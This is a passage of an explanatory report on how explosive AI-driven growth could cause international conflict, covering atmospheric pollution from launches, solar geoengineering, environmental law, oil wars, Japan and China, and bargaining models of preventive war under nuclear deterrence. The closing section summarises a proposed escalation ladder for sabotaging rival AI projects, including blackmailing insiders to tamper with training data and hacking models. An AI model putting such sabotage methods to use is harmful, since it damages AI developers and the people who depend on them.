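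Rockets release soot into the stratosphere, the dry layer that begins 10 to 15 km up, where it can stay for years and absorb sunlight. Near the ground, rain washes soot out within a week or so. Christopher Maloney and colleagues calculated in 2022 that 10,000 tonnes of rocket soot a year, about ten times the amount emitted at the time, would warm parts of the stratosphere by 0.5 to 2 °C and thin the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light.

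If SpaceX launched 18 Starships a day to maintain its planned million satellites, the launches would emit a trivial amount of carbon dioxide, around 0.04% of the world's total. The soot might not be trivial, though there are few measurements for methane engines like Starship's.

Satellites burning up on re-entry and solid-fuel rockets both release alumina (aluminium oxide), which helps chlorine destroy ozone. José Ferreira and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a 250 kg satellite leaves about 30 kg of it. They expected about 360 tonnes a year from the large constellations planned at the time. Retiring 200,000 satellites a year would release 6,000 tonnes even if each weighed only 250 kg, and satellites that carry data centres would weigh much more. Nobody knows how much ozone that would destroy. The loss would harm every country, including those that launch nothing.

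### Cooling the planet alone

A country that had warmed the planet could try to cool it by solar geoengineering, or reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the best-studied method, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 km up, where it would form tiny droplets that spread around the world and last a year or two. The volcano Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines did the same thing in 1991, when it put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the world cooled by roughly half a degree the following year.

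Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere could cool the planet cheaply. Wake Smith, who studies the aircraft this would need, estimated in 2020 that it would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling, less than 0.1% of American output. It would work within a couple of years and offset warming from waste heat as well as greenhouse gases. A leader that had burned coal to win a race could offset most of the resulting warming without slowing down or asking anyone's permission. The extra carbon dioxide would still make the oceans more acidic.

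Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet would change other countries' weather rather than simply restore their old climate. Sunlight drives evaporation, so reflecting it reduces global rainfall by more than the cooling alone would. The effects also depend on where the particles go. Jim Haywood and colleagues found in 2013 that three of the four driest summers between 1900 and 2010 in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, followed large volcanic eruptions in the northern hemisphere. A country that sprayed only in the north, perhaps to save its own Arctic ice, could bring drought to tens of millions of African farmers.

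Careful use of geoengineering might do far less harm. In a 2019 study, Peter Irvine and colleagues simulated geoengineering that offset half of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and found that it made the effects of climate change worse on less than 1% of land. However, they modelled a dimmer Sun instead of actual particles, and such perfectly even cooling is the easiest kind to simulate. Governments also act on what they believe about the weather. In 2018 an Iranian general accused Israel of stealing Iran's clouds, and Iran's chief forecaster said this was impossible. If a country admitted to adjusting the climate, some people would blame it for every failed monsoon, and climate scientists could rarely prove them wrong.

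Stopping suddenly would also be dangerous. The droplets would fall out within a year or two, and most of the hidden warming would return over the following decade. If spraying had hidden 1 °C, the world would warm at about four times its present rate. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that people exaggerate this risk, since a few spare aircraft would be cheap and any large country could take over the spraying. Their argument is convincing for an ordinary accident, but less so for a war between the countries with the aircraft.

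This danger would also protect the leader. A rival that destroyed the spraying aircraft would have to attack airfields in a nuclear-armed country, and would then suffer the warming itself. But the rival would depend on a cooling system that its adversary controlled, which a great power may well find harder to accept than a warmer climate.

### What the law requires

States have had a legal duty not to seriously harm each other with air pollution since at least the Trail Smelter case. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. A tribunal of American, Canadian and Belgian members ruled in 1941 that no state may let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another, and ordered the smelter to limit its emissions. Canada paid the United States $428,000 in all.

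In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, applied a similar duty to the climate. In a unanimous advisory opinion, the judges said that both general international law and the climate treaties require states to use their best efforts to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that fails to restrain its fossil-fuel use, or keeps subsidising it, may be breaking the law. Other states could then demand that it stop, and that it pay compensation if they can show a close enough link between its conduct and their losses. The duty would still bind the United States, which left the Paris climate agreement in January 2026.

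Enforcement is difficult. An advisory opinion binds nobody directly, and the court can hear a case between two states only if both have accepted its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China and Russia have never given theirs. The Security Council could enforce a judgment, but those three countries have vetoes there. The committee that oversees the Paris agreement cannot punish anyone. The Law of the Sea Convention does have compulsory courts, and in 2024 its tribunal advised that greenhouse gases count as marine pollution, but China has already ignored a ruling against it over the South China Sea.

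There are even fewer international rules on solar geoengineering. A 1977 treaty that the United States, Russia and China have all joined bans changing the environment as a weapon, but it permits peaceful uses. In 2010 the members of the UN biodiversity convention asked governments to hold off on large-scale geoengineering, but the request isn't binding and the United States isn't a member of the convention.

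Trade offers the only real leverage. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports such as steel, cement and aluminium, a policy that China and India have condemned. The charge gives exporters a reason to cut emissions, but it would have little effect on a leader that made and used nearly everything at home.

### How states have answered environmental harm

Governments have mostly answered pollution from abroad with protests, research and eventually treaties. Acid rain is the clearest example. By the 1970s, sulphur from British and German power stations was killing fish in Scandinavian lakes, and Britain spent years denying responsibility. In 1979 more than 30 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed a convention on cross-border air pollution. It contained no firm limits at first, but later agreements added them, and Europe's sulphur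 emissions have since fallen by well over 70%. Canada pressed the United States about its own acid rain for more than a decade before Congress required deep cuts in 1990. The worst of the hostility seems to have been verbal, as in 1993, when Norway's environment minister called his British counterpart a "drittsekk", which newspapers translated as "shitbag".

The ozone agreement went further because it had a means of enforcement. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased the gases out. It banned members from trading in them with non-members, and a fund later paid poorer countries to switch. Every country eventually joined. In 2018 monitoring stations detected an unexplained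 rise in emissions of one of the banned gases, and scientists traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

Force has occasionally been used in disputes over pollution. In one case, the polluter used it against a small country that had no means of hitting back. When France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere above its Pacific islands, New Zealand sued it and in 1973 sent two frigates to the test area in protest. In 1985, by which time the tests had moved underground, French agents sank a Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. When New Zealand jailed two of the agents, France obstructed imports of New Zealand food until the two governments settled.

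Past pollution disputes stayed quiet partly because the countries complaining had little power over the polluter, and a leader would have more power over its neighbours than France had over New Zealand. Another reason is that scrubbers and substitutes for CFCs were cheap compared with the damage they prevented. No government expected to lose its place in the world by adopting them, but one that went clean at the start of an industrial explosion might.

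Governments also took thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs to agree on binding limits. An economy that doubled every year would grow about 8,000-fold in that time, if it had enough room. Governments could shorten the delay by agreeing on limits early, as they did for ozone before anyone had measured much harm to human health. Rules requiring scrubbers and a switch from coal to gas would be the easiest to accept, because they would slow a leading country very little.

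## Whether growing states have fought over resources

Governments have usually responded without force to pollution from other countries' growth. But growth also consumes oil, metal and land, and many people expect states to fight over those. Industrial economies have been growing and reaching abroad for about two centuries, so their history is a partial test of that expectation.

### Lateral pressure before 1914

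The political scientists Nazli Choucri and Robert North developed the best-known theory of how growth leads to war, the theory of lateral pressure. Choucri's *The Theory of Lateral Pressure* (2017) defines lateral pressure as the tendency of states, firms and other organizations to extend their activities and influence beyond their borders. In this theory, a growing population with better technology wants more resources than its own land can supply, so it looks for them abroad. Other growing states do the same, and their interests collide.

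Choucri and North (1975), in *Nations in conflict*, expressed this as a system of equations and fitted it to data on the great powers from 1870 to 1914. In the equations, expansion, collisions of interest, military spending, alliances and violent behaviour can each feed the others. They found that growth in population and income was strongly linked to expansion abroad, and that expansion was linked to arms spending, alliances and dangerous encounters. They concluded that such a spiral leads to war "almost inevitably".

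This is close to the claim that explosive growth must end in a collision, but the period is a poor test of it. Nearly everything in Europe was growing in those 45 years, which ended in a world war, so almost any rising trend would appear to lead to war. The war also began over Austria's quarrel with Serbia rather than over a mine or a colony. Germany did put the French ore field at Briey on a list of war aims, but only in September 1914, a month into the fighting.

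The fastest-growing large power of the period was the United States, whose share of world output rose from about 9% in 1870 to 19% in 1913. It overtook Britain, and the two countries quarrelled over the borders of Venezuela and Alaska, but they settled both disputes by arbitration. The theory can partly explain this, because Americans had plentiful land and ore at home. That is mildly encouraging for a leader with a large territory, at least until it has used up the land and resources there.

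Pearson, Rudd and Baumann (1978), in *Critical Analysis of Two System Level Approaches to the Study of War*, reduced the theory to two formulas:

demands = population × technology / resources

lateral pressure = demands × specialised capabilities

Each term stands for the change in a quantity, and specialised capabilities are the means of acting abroad, such as navies and merchant ships. Pearson and colleagues doubted that the arithmetic is very meaningful. If steel output per person measures technology and land area measures resources, demands come out in tonnes of steel per acre, a poor measure of how hard citizens press their government. They also pointed out that a merchant fleet can make war unnecessary by letting a country trade for what it needs.

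They then tested a simpler version on ten Asian states between 1950 and 1970, from the Soviet Union, China and India down to Nepal. They multiplied population by energy use, divided by land area, and multiplied the result by the number of soldiers. States averaged about 65,000 in years when they clashed with a neighbour, compared with 16,000 for states at peace. But a state's growth from one year to the next explained little of the variation in disputes. Changes in demands accounted for less than 1% of it, and changes in the number of soldiers for about 6%.

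The strong states in this sample fought more, whether or not they were growing. China may be an exception, because its energy use rose sharply in the late 1950s, when it was also fighting on more than one front. But it was fighting over islands held by Taiwan and the Himalayan border with India, and neither conflict had much to do with raw materials. The sample is small, and Pearson and colleagues admit that hostility may have caused some of the military growth. Still, if power matters more than growth, a leading state might become dangerous because it can get its way by force, even if it lacks no resources.

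A recent model of competition over AI has much the same structure as lateral pressure theory. In Clancy and Naugle's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a country expands its computing with its own electricity, water and skilled workers until these run short, then turns to foreign supplies. Meanwhile, its rival tries to cut off those inputs through sabotage, economic pressure or outright attack. The model is a diagram of causes and effects with no data behind it, so it shows how such a conflict might work but not how likely it is. It also includes a possibility the older theory mostly leaves out, that a rival may attack a growing country's supplies at home as well as compete for those abroad.

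### Wars for oil

Oil is a strong test of whether states fight over resources, because it has fuelled nearly every modern economy and army. Meierding (2020), in *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, examined 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 over territory known or believed to contain oil or gas. None was what Meierding calls a classic oil war, a major war fought to obtain oil. About 20 were "oil spats", which were brief, killed few people and never escalated. Most were between countries that already disliked each other, such as Greece and Turkey.

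Oil shaped some wars that had begun for other reasons. British troops seized Mosul at the end of the First World War partly for its oil, and Germany drove towards the oilfields of the Caucasus in 1942. The hardest case for Meierding's argument is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, because Iraq was short of money and wanted a higher oil price. Captured Iraqi records suggest that Saddam Hussein also believed the United States was engineering his economic crisis to overthrow him, and that he saw the invasion as his only way to survive.

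Meierding argues that seizing oil is rarely worth the trouble and that buying it is much easier. An invader may wreck the wells, then has to control a hostile population, faces sanctions or a counter-attack from other countries, and scares off the companies that would have run the fields. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion of Meierding's book, notes that states avoided oil wars when a barrel cost less than $10 and when it cost more than $145. It also cites Aaron Wolf's finding that states fought no wars and only seven skirmishes over water between 1918 and 1994.

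Sorting wars by motive takes judgement, and a stricter or looser definition would change the count. Kikuta (2026), in *Claimability in International Relations*, avoids this problem by using the luck involved in drilling. Companies have drilled more than 600,000 exploratory wells. Politics and prices affect how many they drill, but whether a given well strikes a giant field is largely luck. Kikuta compared militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to wars, between pairs of states before and after such strikes, with pairs that had no strike as a control.

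Giant oil and gas discoveries overall had no detectable effect on the chance of a militarised dispute. But when the field lay in an area that both states could plausibly claim under international norms, that chance rose by 11.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 4.6%. The effect lasted for decades. Most of the increase came from minor clashes, and the discoveries did not make war more likely. Discoveries in these areas also led the states to build up their armed forces but not to produce more oil or gas, presumably because a rival might attack an expensive platform there.

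Kikuta illustrates this with two gas fields that China found close together in the East China Sea, Pinghu in 1983 and Chunxiao in 1995. Chunxiao lay slightly nearer the disputed area, so Japan could claim an interest in it but not in Pinghu, and the dispute that followed was over Chunxiao. In 2008 the two governments agreed to develop gas in the area jointly, but they never carried out the agreement.

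These results suggest that a fast-growing leader's demand for Chilean copper would not cause much fighting by itself, because the copper clearly belongs to Chile. Ownership is much less clear for a solar field on the high seas or a crowded band of low orbit. Kikuta's data cover only land and national waters, not these places, but the pattern suggests that unclear ownership is a bigger danger than scarcity.

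Oil also leads to conflict for reasons that have little to do with seizing it. Colgan's *Petro-Aggression* finds that states whose net oil exports make up at least 10% of GDP get into militarised disputes over 50% more often than other states. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Colgan's figures show that these states are 94% more likely than others to start a conflict and 56% more likely to be in one, which suggests that they are not mainly being attacked for their oil. The aggression that oil money finances comes mostly from governments that came to power by revolution.

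This finding is uncertain. In *Oil and War*, Colgan responds to critics who argue that it depends on a single war, between Iran and Iraq from 1980 to 1988, and that the effect of revolutionary oil states is no longer statistically significant once that war is accounted for. Colgan also counts more kinds of connection to oil than Meierding does, including oil money for rebels, and links between a quarter and a half of the wars between states since 1973 to oil. Their findings are compatible, because oil can make many wars possible even if states rarely fight to capture it. A country that grew rich from its own industry as suddenly as others have from oil might become more aggressive for the same reason, though its government would probably matter more than its wealth.

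### Whether conquest pays

Conquerors can seize factories as well as oilfields, and they have sometimes profited from the factories. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman studied occupations of industrial countries, including Nazi rule in western Europe and Soviet rule in eastern Europe. He found that a ruthless conqueror could extract a great deal, because modern industry is concentrated and people who depend on wages and ration cards can't easily refuse to work. Occupied France paid Germany more than a third of its output in 1941 and about half in 1943. France and Belgium had a harder time when they occupied the Ruhr in 1923, because German miners and railwaymen stopped work, but the resistance collapsed within a year.

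Stephen Brooks argued in *Producing Security* (2005) that conquering the most advanced economies has become less profitable. Firms now spread production over many countries, so a conqueror would capture only part of a supply chain. Foreign investors would leave, and it is harder to force people to invent things than to dig coal. Brooks doesn't extend the argument to poorer countries that live by selling raw materials, and those are the countries a fast-growing leading state would need most.

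Automation would undermine both arguments, because a conqueror with AI to do the work would need neither Brooks's skilled workers nor Liberman's obedient population. It would want the land and the ore, and could bring its own robots to work them, but it would have little use for captured factories, since it could build better ones at home in a year or two. Conquering industrial countries would therefore probably be less profitable than it was in 1940, even if robots made mining regions cheaper to hold.

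### When a state expects to lose its suppliers

Most studies find that trade makes war between two countries somewhat less likely, though *Desperate Measures* (2020) notes that scholars still argue about this, partly because countries at war often keep trading. The political scientist Dale Copeland offers a way to reconcile the disagreement. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, he argues that the effect of trade depends on whether a state expects that trade to continue. A country that relies on imports has good reason to stay at peace if it expects them to keep flowing, but if it expects to be cut off, its dependence gives it a reason to seize what it needs while it still can.

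Snyder (2015) reviewed this theory at length in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*. Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that it doesn't explain what produces the expectations. This is a weakness because a historian who knows that a war broke out can usually find a minister who was pessimistic about trade beforehand.

The theory casts doubt on the idea that a country could outgrow its rivals peacefully. If the leading country kept its best technology to itself, other countries would expect worse trade with it. If they responded by withholding minerals, the leader would expect its own imports to get worse too. *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland 2022) applied the theory to China and Russia, whose threats that year seemed to show the limits of trade as a force for peace. Russia had invaded Ukraine even though the European Union was its biggest gas customer.

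### Japan before and after 1945

Japan relied on imported materials both before and after 1945, but it went to war only in the earlier period. The Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) estimates that in the 1930s Japan bought half of its crude oil from the United States and a quarter from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Other estimates put the American share nearer 80%.

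Japanese officers had seen Germany run short of food and materials under blockade in the First World War, and many concluded that Japan needed an empire that could supply itself. The army seized Manchuria, with its coal and iron, in 1931. By then the Depression had led Western countries to raise tariffs against Japanese goods, which made trade look like a less reliable source of materials. In 1937 Japan began a full-scale war in China, which used so much fuel that Japan became more dependent on American oil, despite its aim of self-sufficiency.

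When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets, which cut off trade and oil. Japan expected its fuel oil to run out in two years, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. In return for restoring trade, Washington wanted Japan to leave China and Indochina and abandon its alliance with Germany and Italy. The Dutch joined the embargo although they knew it exposed the East Indies to attack, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Netherlands East Indies Campaign 1941–42*. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a little over four months after the freeze and captured the Dutch oilfields early in 1942.

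Historians disagree about whether this was a war for oil. *Oil Empire and Japan's Southern Advance* (Walker, 2024) treats the Pacific war as a resource war, while Meierding regards the attack on the Indies as a continuation of the war in China. Lehmann (2009) argues that the United States had encouraged Japan's dependence on American oil as part of a long-term strategy, and used the embargo deliberately. All three can be partly right. Oil explains when and where Japan attacked, but there would have been no embargo if Japan had not been conquering its neighbours.

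Japan's seizure of oil to its south worked badly. Japan had imported about 37 million barrels in 1940, but American submarines sank so many of its tankers that only about 15 million barrels arrived from the south in 1943 and 5 million in 1944.

After 1945 Japan had no empire and a much smaller territory, so lateral pressure should have been intense. Its economy grew nearly eightfold between 1950 and 1973, and its steel output rose from 5 million tonnes to almost 120 million. By 1973 it was importing nearly 50 times as much oil as in 1940. It bought this oil, and the iron ore for its steel, peacefully. Australia had banned iron ore exports in 1938, when a Japanese company was trying to develop a mine there. It lifted the ban in 1960 and soon became Japan's largest supplier of iron ore.

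Japan also got through another oil shock without fighting. When Arab producers cut their oil exports in 1973, Japan called on Israel to withdraw from occupied land, and the producers soon reclassified Japan as a friendly country. It then built up reserves and invested in nuclear power and natural gas.

Growth still led to confrontation, but over markets. In 1987 the United States put 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese electronics in a dispute over computer chips. Washington was concerned about the threat Japan posed to American industries, not about how much iron ore Japan used.

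The comparison supports Copeland's argument, since Japan's dependence grew while its expectations of trade improved. But Japan had also lost a war, American troops were based there, and its new constitution renounced war. The US Navy protected the routes its tankers used. A leading state trying to outgrow all others would have no stronger ally to guarantee its supplies, and its rivals might not want to sell to it.

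### China since 1980

China is a better test in one respect, because it is a nuclear power outside the American alliance system. Its economy has grown about 40-fold since 1980, doubling roughly every eight years. It imports over two-thirds of its oil, much of it along sea routes that the US Navy could close, and it buys most of the world's seaborne iron ore.

China has fought no major war in that time. Its last was with Vietnam in 1979, before the boom. In 2020 its soldiers killed 20 Indian soldiers in a fight on a barren Himalayan border with little to mine. At sea it has behaved more as lateral pressure theory predicts. It presses its neighbours in the South China Sea partly over fish and gas, though Meierding thinks hegemonic ambition is the more dangerous motive there.

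China's dependence on imports has sometimes restrained it. In 2020 Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, and China responded by restricting imports of Australian coal, wine and barley. It did not restrict iron ore, since Australia supplied about 60% of what it imported. China has also spent heavily on reserves, pipelines and electric cars to reduce its need for foreign oil. That looks like preparation for having its supply cut off, which could be a bad sign on Copeland's theory, but it also gives China less reason to seize resources.

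China used its rare-earth controls as an economic weapon in 2025, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Growth has therefore led to an economic confrontation between the two largest economies, though more over technology and trade than over access to ore.

### Venezuela and Greenland in 2026

American actions in Venezuela in 2026 cast some doubt on the claim that states don't fight for oil. On 3 January American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, whom American prosecutors had charged with drug trafficking. President Trump said the United States would run the country for a time and that American companies would repair its oil industry. A few days later he announced that Venezuela's interim authorities would hand over 30 to 50 million barrels of oil for the United States to sell.

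Oil clearly mattered, but the United States did not need it. The country was already the world's largest oil producer, and 50 million barrels is about two and a half days of American consumption. Trump also wanted to stop drugs and migrants and to reduce Chinese and Russian influence in the region. Meierding's book distinguishes seizing oilfields from changing a government to alter how it uses its oil, and the attack on Venezuela fits the second better. The attack also ran into one of the obstacles Meierding describes when the head of ExxonMobil told Trump that Venezuela was "uninvestable" under its existing laws.

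China had been buying most of Venezuela's oil and had lent it billions of dollars, so the attack on a weak state also affected a rival's interests. China condemned the operation but did not use force. The case fits the pattern Pearson and colleagues found in Asia, where strength predicted clashes better than growth did.

Greenland belongs to Denmark, an American ally, and has large undeveloped deposits of rare earths. In January 2026 Trump threatened to impose tariffs of 10%, rising to 25% in June, on eight European countries until they agreed to an American purchase of the island. He dropped the threat on 21 January, after talks with the head of NATO, and said he would not use force. This was a confrontation because he threatened economic force to obtain territory.

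The role of minerals is less clear. In January 2025, Trump's incoming national security adviser said the interest in Greenland was about critical minerals, but that December Trump said he wanted it for national security, not minerals. American companies could already invest in Greenland's mines, and the United States had a military base there. Scarcity therefore doesn't explain the threat very well, and a leading state with a much larger economy might make similar demands for things it didn't need.

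### What a faster economy would change

None of these countries grew nearly as fast as an industrial explosion would. China's iron ore imports rose from about 70 million tonnes in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2020, roughly four doublings in 20 years. The price rose from under $20 a tonne to a peak above $180, and mining companies in Australia and Brazil had time to open mines and build railways and ports. An economy that doubled every year would need the same increase in four years.

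Diplomats would also have less time to settle each dispute. Meierding's 20 oil spats took place over almost a century, about one every five years, while world output grew roughly 20-fold, or a little over four doublings. If the number of such disputes depends on how much the economy grows rather than on how many years pass, a world that doubled its output every year would have about five a year. Each might be as minor as those in the past, but governments would be handling several at once.

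No country has come close to the size that outgrowing requires, either. The United States produced only about 27% of world output in 1950, even after a war had wrecked most of its competitors. Many of the past restraints on growing states depended on other countries being strong. Iraq had to leave Kuwait because a coalition drove it out, and Japan gave in to the Arab producers because it couldn't do without their oil. A country with 90% of world output would have much less to fear from sanctions, and could replace most suppliers with its own factories. Those factories would also give it less reason to take anything from abroad, but the evidence from past growth can't show whether that would outweigh the weaker restraints.

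## Why a nuclear-armed rival might fight, bargain or give way

In the past, a growing state's rivals could usually hope to hold it back by force with losses they could bear. A nuclear-armed rival of a fast-growing leader would face a harder choice, because it could not destroy the leader's cities without losing its own, and it would become weaker relative to the leader each year it waited. Political scientists have a theory, based on simple arithmetic, of when states in this position fight and when they settle.

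### Why states fight when both would gain from a deal

Because war is wasteful, two states that would end up with a certain division of territory after fighting would both do better to agree on it beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fail to reach such an agreement.

In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that leaves each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose one state would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c₁ and c₂ as fractions of the stake. Both prefer peace if that state's share lies between

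p − c₁ and p + c₂

Such a share always exists if war costs anything at all, and the range widens as war gets costlier.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why states still fight. The first is hidden information. A government knows its own strength and resolve better than its opponent does, and it has reason to exaggerate both. If both sides in the example felt certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split of the $100 could satisfy them both. Talking may not help, because each side expects the other to bluff. The second is a commitment problem. One side may have good reason to break a deal later, and no higher authority can hold it to its word.

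He gives less weight to the idea that some disputed things cannot be divided. States can pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. They can also trade one issue against another or take turns, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out building contracts. Copper, ocean and orbits are easier to divide than a throne or a holy site, so a dispute over them is a weak reason for war in itself.

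### What a fast shift in power does

Fearon applies the commitment problem to preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one. He argues that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, rather than a later attack, as people usually assume.

Suppose a leader and a rival both want something worth 10 units. The rival has an even chance of winning a war over it today, but only a one-in-ten chance once the leader has pulled ahead. If war does 1 unit of damage to each side, fighting today is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the rival. If the rival waits, and the two sides later divide the stake in line with their strength, it gets about 1. The leader wouldn't concede more than 2, since it could expect 8 from fighting. The rival therefore attacks now, because waiting would leave it with 2 at most.

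War leaves each side with 4, while an even split would give each side 5. The leader might sincerely promise an even split today, but both sides know that in a few years it will be able to demand nine-tenths.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) generalized this logic. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the leader can secure 4 by fighting today and 8 by fighting later, a shift of 4, while peace saves only the two sides' war costs, which total 2. If the rival's chance of winning fell only from 0.5 to 0.4, the shift would be 1 and the two could settle.

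Speed matters because the leader can concede only so much before power shifts in its favor. Suppose the two sides are disputing a fishing ground that yields 0.5 a year, and both discount future income by 5% a year. The leader can offer at most the whole catch until power has shifted. If the rival's chance of winning fell steadily over eight years, that catch and the rival's share afterwards would together be worth about 4, just enough to keep the peace. If it fell over three years, they would be worth little more than 2, and the rival would fight. The numbers are invented, so eight years isn't a forecast. But Binder's transition model has the United States growing 27-fold in seven to ten years, and machines that doubled every few months would leave much less time for concessions.

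### The same choice with nuclear weapons

If war would be nuclear and cost each side 6, fighting today is worth 5 − 6 = −1 to the rival, while waiting is still worth about 1, so the rival waits. A real nuclear war would cost far more than 60% of any ordinary prize, so the table also shows a cost of 50.

| What the rival does | War costs each side 1 | War costs each side 6 | War costs each side 50 |
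|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks now | 4 | −1 | −45 |
| Waits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sabotages the leader, with a 5% risk of war | 4.5 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

The last row covers the case where sabotage sets the rival back 0.5 and stops the leader from pulling ahead, so the rival keeps an equal share. Sabotage then beats waiting even when nuclear war would be ruinous, as long as the risk of war stays below about 7%. If sabotage worked only half the time, waiting would be better when the loss from war is 50. In this example, nuclear weapons therefore rule out a deliberate all-out attack but not smaller attacks.

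Nuclear weapons also weaken the link between strength and the terms of a deal. Once the leader has pulled ahead, it could get 9 − 6 = 3 from a nuclear war, so it would give up as much as 7 of the 10 at stake to avoid one, while the rival would settle for almost nothing rather than fight. Many divisions are therefore possible, and the result depends on which side seems more willing to risk nuclear war.

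Uncertainty about this readiness can make even a rational leader gamble with nuclear war. Suppose the leader can leave the rival 4 today and be sure of peace, or demand the whole stake of 10. The leader sees a 90% chance that the rival would give way and a 10% chance that it cares enough about the stake to fight. If the leader's losses from war are 6, demanding everything is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.9, compared with 6 for the safe offer, so the leader accepts a 10% chance of nuclear war. If those losses were 50, the leader would gamble only if it put the chance of a fight below about 7%. Powell describes this as a trade-off between risk and return, and finds that the best offer usually carries some risk of war.

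The rival, meanwhile, doesn't know whether it will still be able to retaliate in a few years. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a large enough industrial lead could end deterrence. The leader might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile and send tiny drones to find and disable the weapons on the ground. He thinks a country only a year or two behind might have no chance. Pimpale makes a similar argument about cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage, but if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would have it.

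Others doubt that a nuclear arsenal would be so easy to defeat. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the weapons are old, simple and not connected to any network, and that churning seawater limits how far away a submarine can be heard, however intelligent the listener. A government could also let more officers order a launch, so that killing its president would not prevent one.

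The rival could have reason to attack without being sure that its deterrent will fail. If being at the leader's mercy were worth −10 to it and nuclear war −1, it would do better to attack once it thought the chance of losing its deterrent was above 18%. If nuclear war were worth −45, it would never attack for this reason, but the case for sabotage would be much stronger.

Powell adds that war can start without a sudden shift in power, because a state may find that deterring an opponent forever costs more than trying once to remove the threat. A rival could reach that point if it had to buy ten missiles for every one it used to need, year after year.

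### Wars that neither side chooses

A war can also start by accident, or because each side fears that the other is about to strike. Fearon compares the second case to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. If striking first brings a large enough advantage, neither side can believe the other's promise of peace. Fearon doubts that this problem alone has started wars, since even in July 1914 he finds no leaders reasoning quite this way, but he thinks it makes other quarrels more dangerous.

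A leader's growth could create such fears long before the leader could disarm its rivals. Pimpale expects that governments that merely think their deterrent might fail will enlarge their arsenals, allow less time for decisions, and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors report an attack. Goldstein and Salib expect some governments to consider "dead hand" systems, which would fire automatically unless someone regularly cancelled the launch. They call such systems extraordinarily dangerous because they make an accidental or rogue launch more likely.

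The risk of accidental nuclear war adds up over time. If a tense rivalry carried a 1% chance of such a war each year, the chance over ten years would be about 10%. At 2% a year, it would be about 18%. Nobody knows the true figures, but a rival that decides to wait could still end up at war.

### Fear of the growth itself

The model separates two kinds of dispute that people often treat as one. In the first, both sides want the same mine, orbit or stretch of sea, and they can usually divide it or one can pay the other for it. In the second, the rival fears that the leader's growth will weaken its position in every future bargain between them, and the leader can't settle that by giving up a mine.

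Some resources belong in both categories because they are sources of power. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939, which followed Finland's refusal to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press them for more. Powell shows that the danger in such cases comes from sudden shifts in power. The two sides can keep bargaining if each concession shifts the balance only slightly, but a concession that hands over a decisive position can lead to war. Unlike most copper mines, waters where missile submarines patrol and orbits suitable for missile interceptors are positions of this kind.

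A rival could easily come to fear a country's growth before the two collide over territory or resources. The United States has enough land to reach half of world output without taking any territory or sea from a rival. Its main point of contact with a rival would be minerals, since it already depends on China to refine many of them.

A rival would gain the most by acting during the slow first doubling, when an embargo or sabotage would do the most damage. But the evidence of explosive growth would be weakest then, so a government would have to take a serious risk based on a forecast that most economists reject.

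Fearon argues that German leaders ran a serious risk of a general war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing strength. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but he thinks the promise wasn't worth making because it was so obviously unenforceable. He doubts that fear of Russian growth caused the war alone, but it made German leaders more willing to gamble in a crisis that had other causes.

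### Preventive sabotage

A preventive attack between nuclear powers would most likely take the form of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will disable any rival AI project that threatens to give one country control over the rest. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

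They describe a series of escalating measures. A state would begin with spying, then move to hidden sabotage, such as blackmailing insiders into tampering with training data or hacking a project so that its AI turns out worse than expected. After that would come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. Hiding data centres underground would be a poor defence, because construction would take three to five times as long and a rival could attack the site before it was finished.

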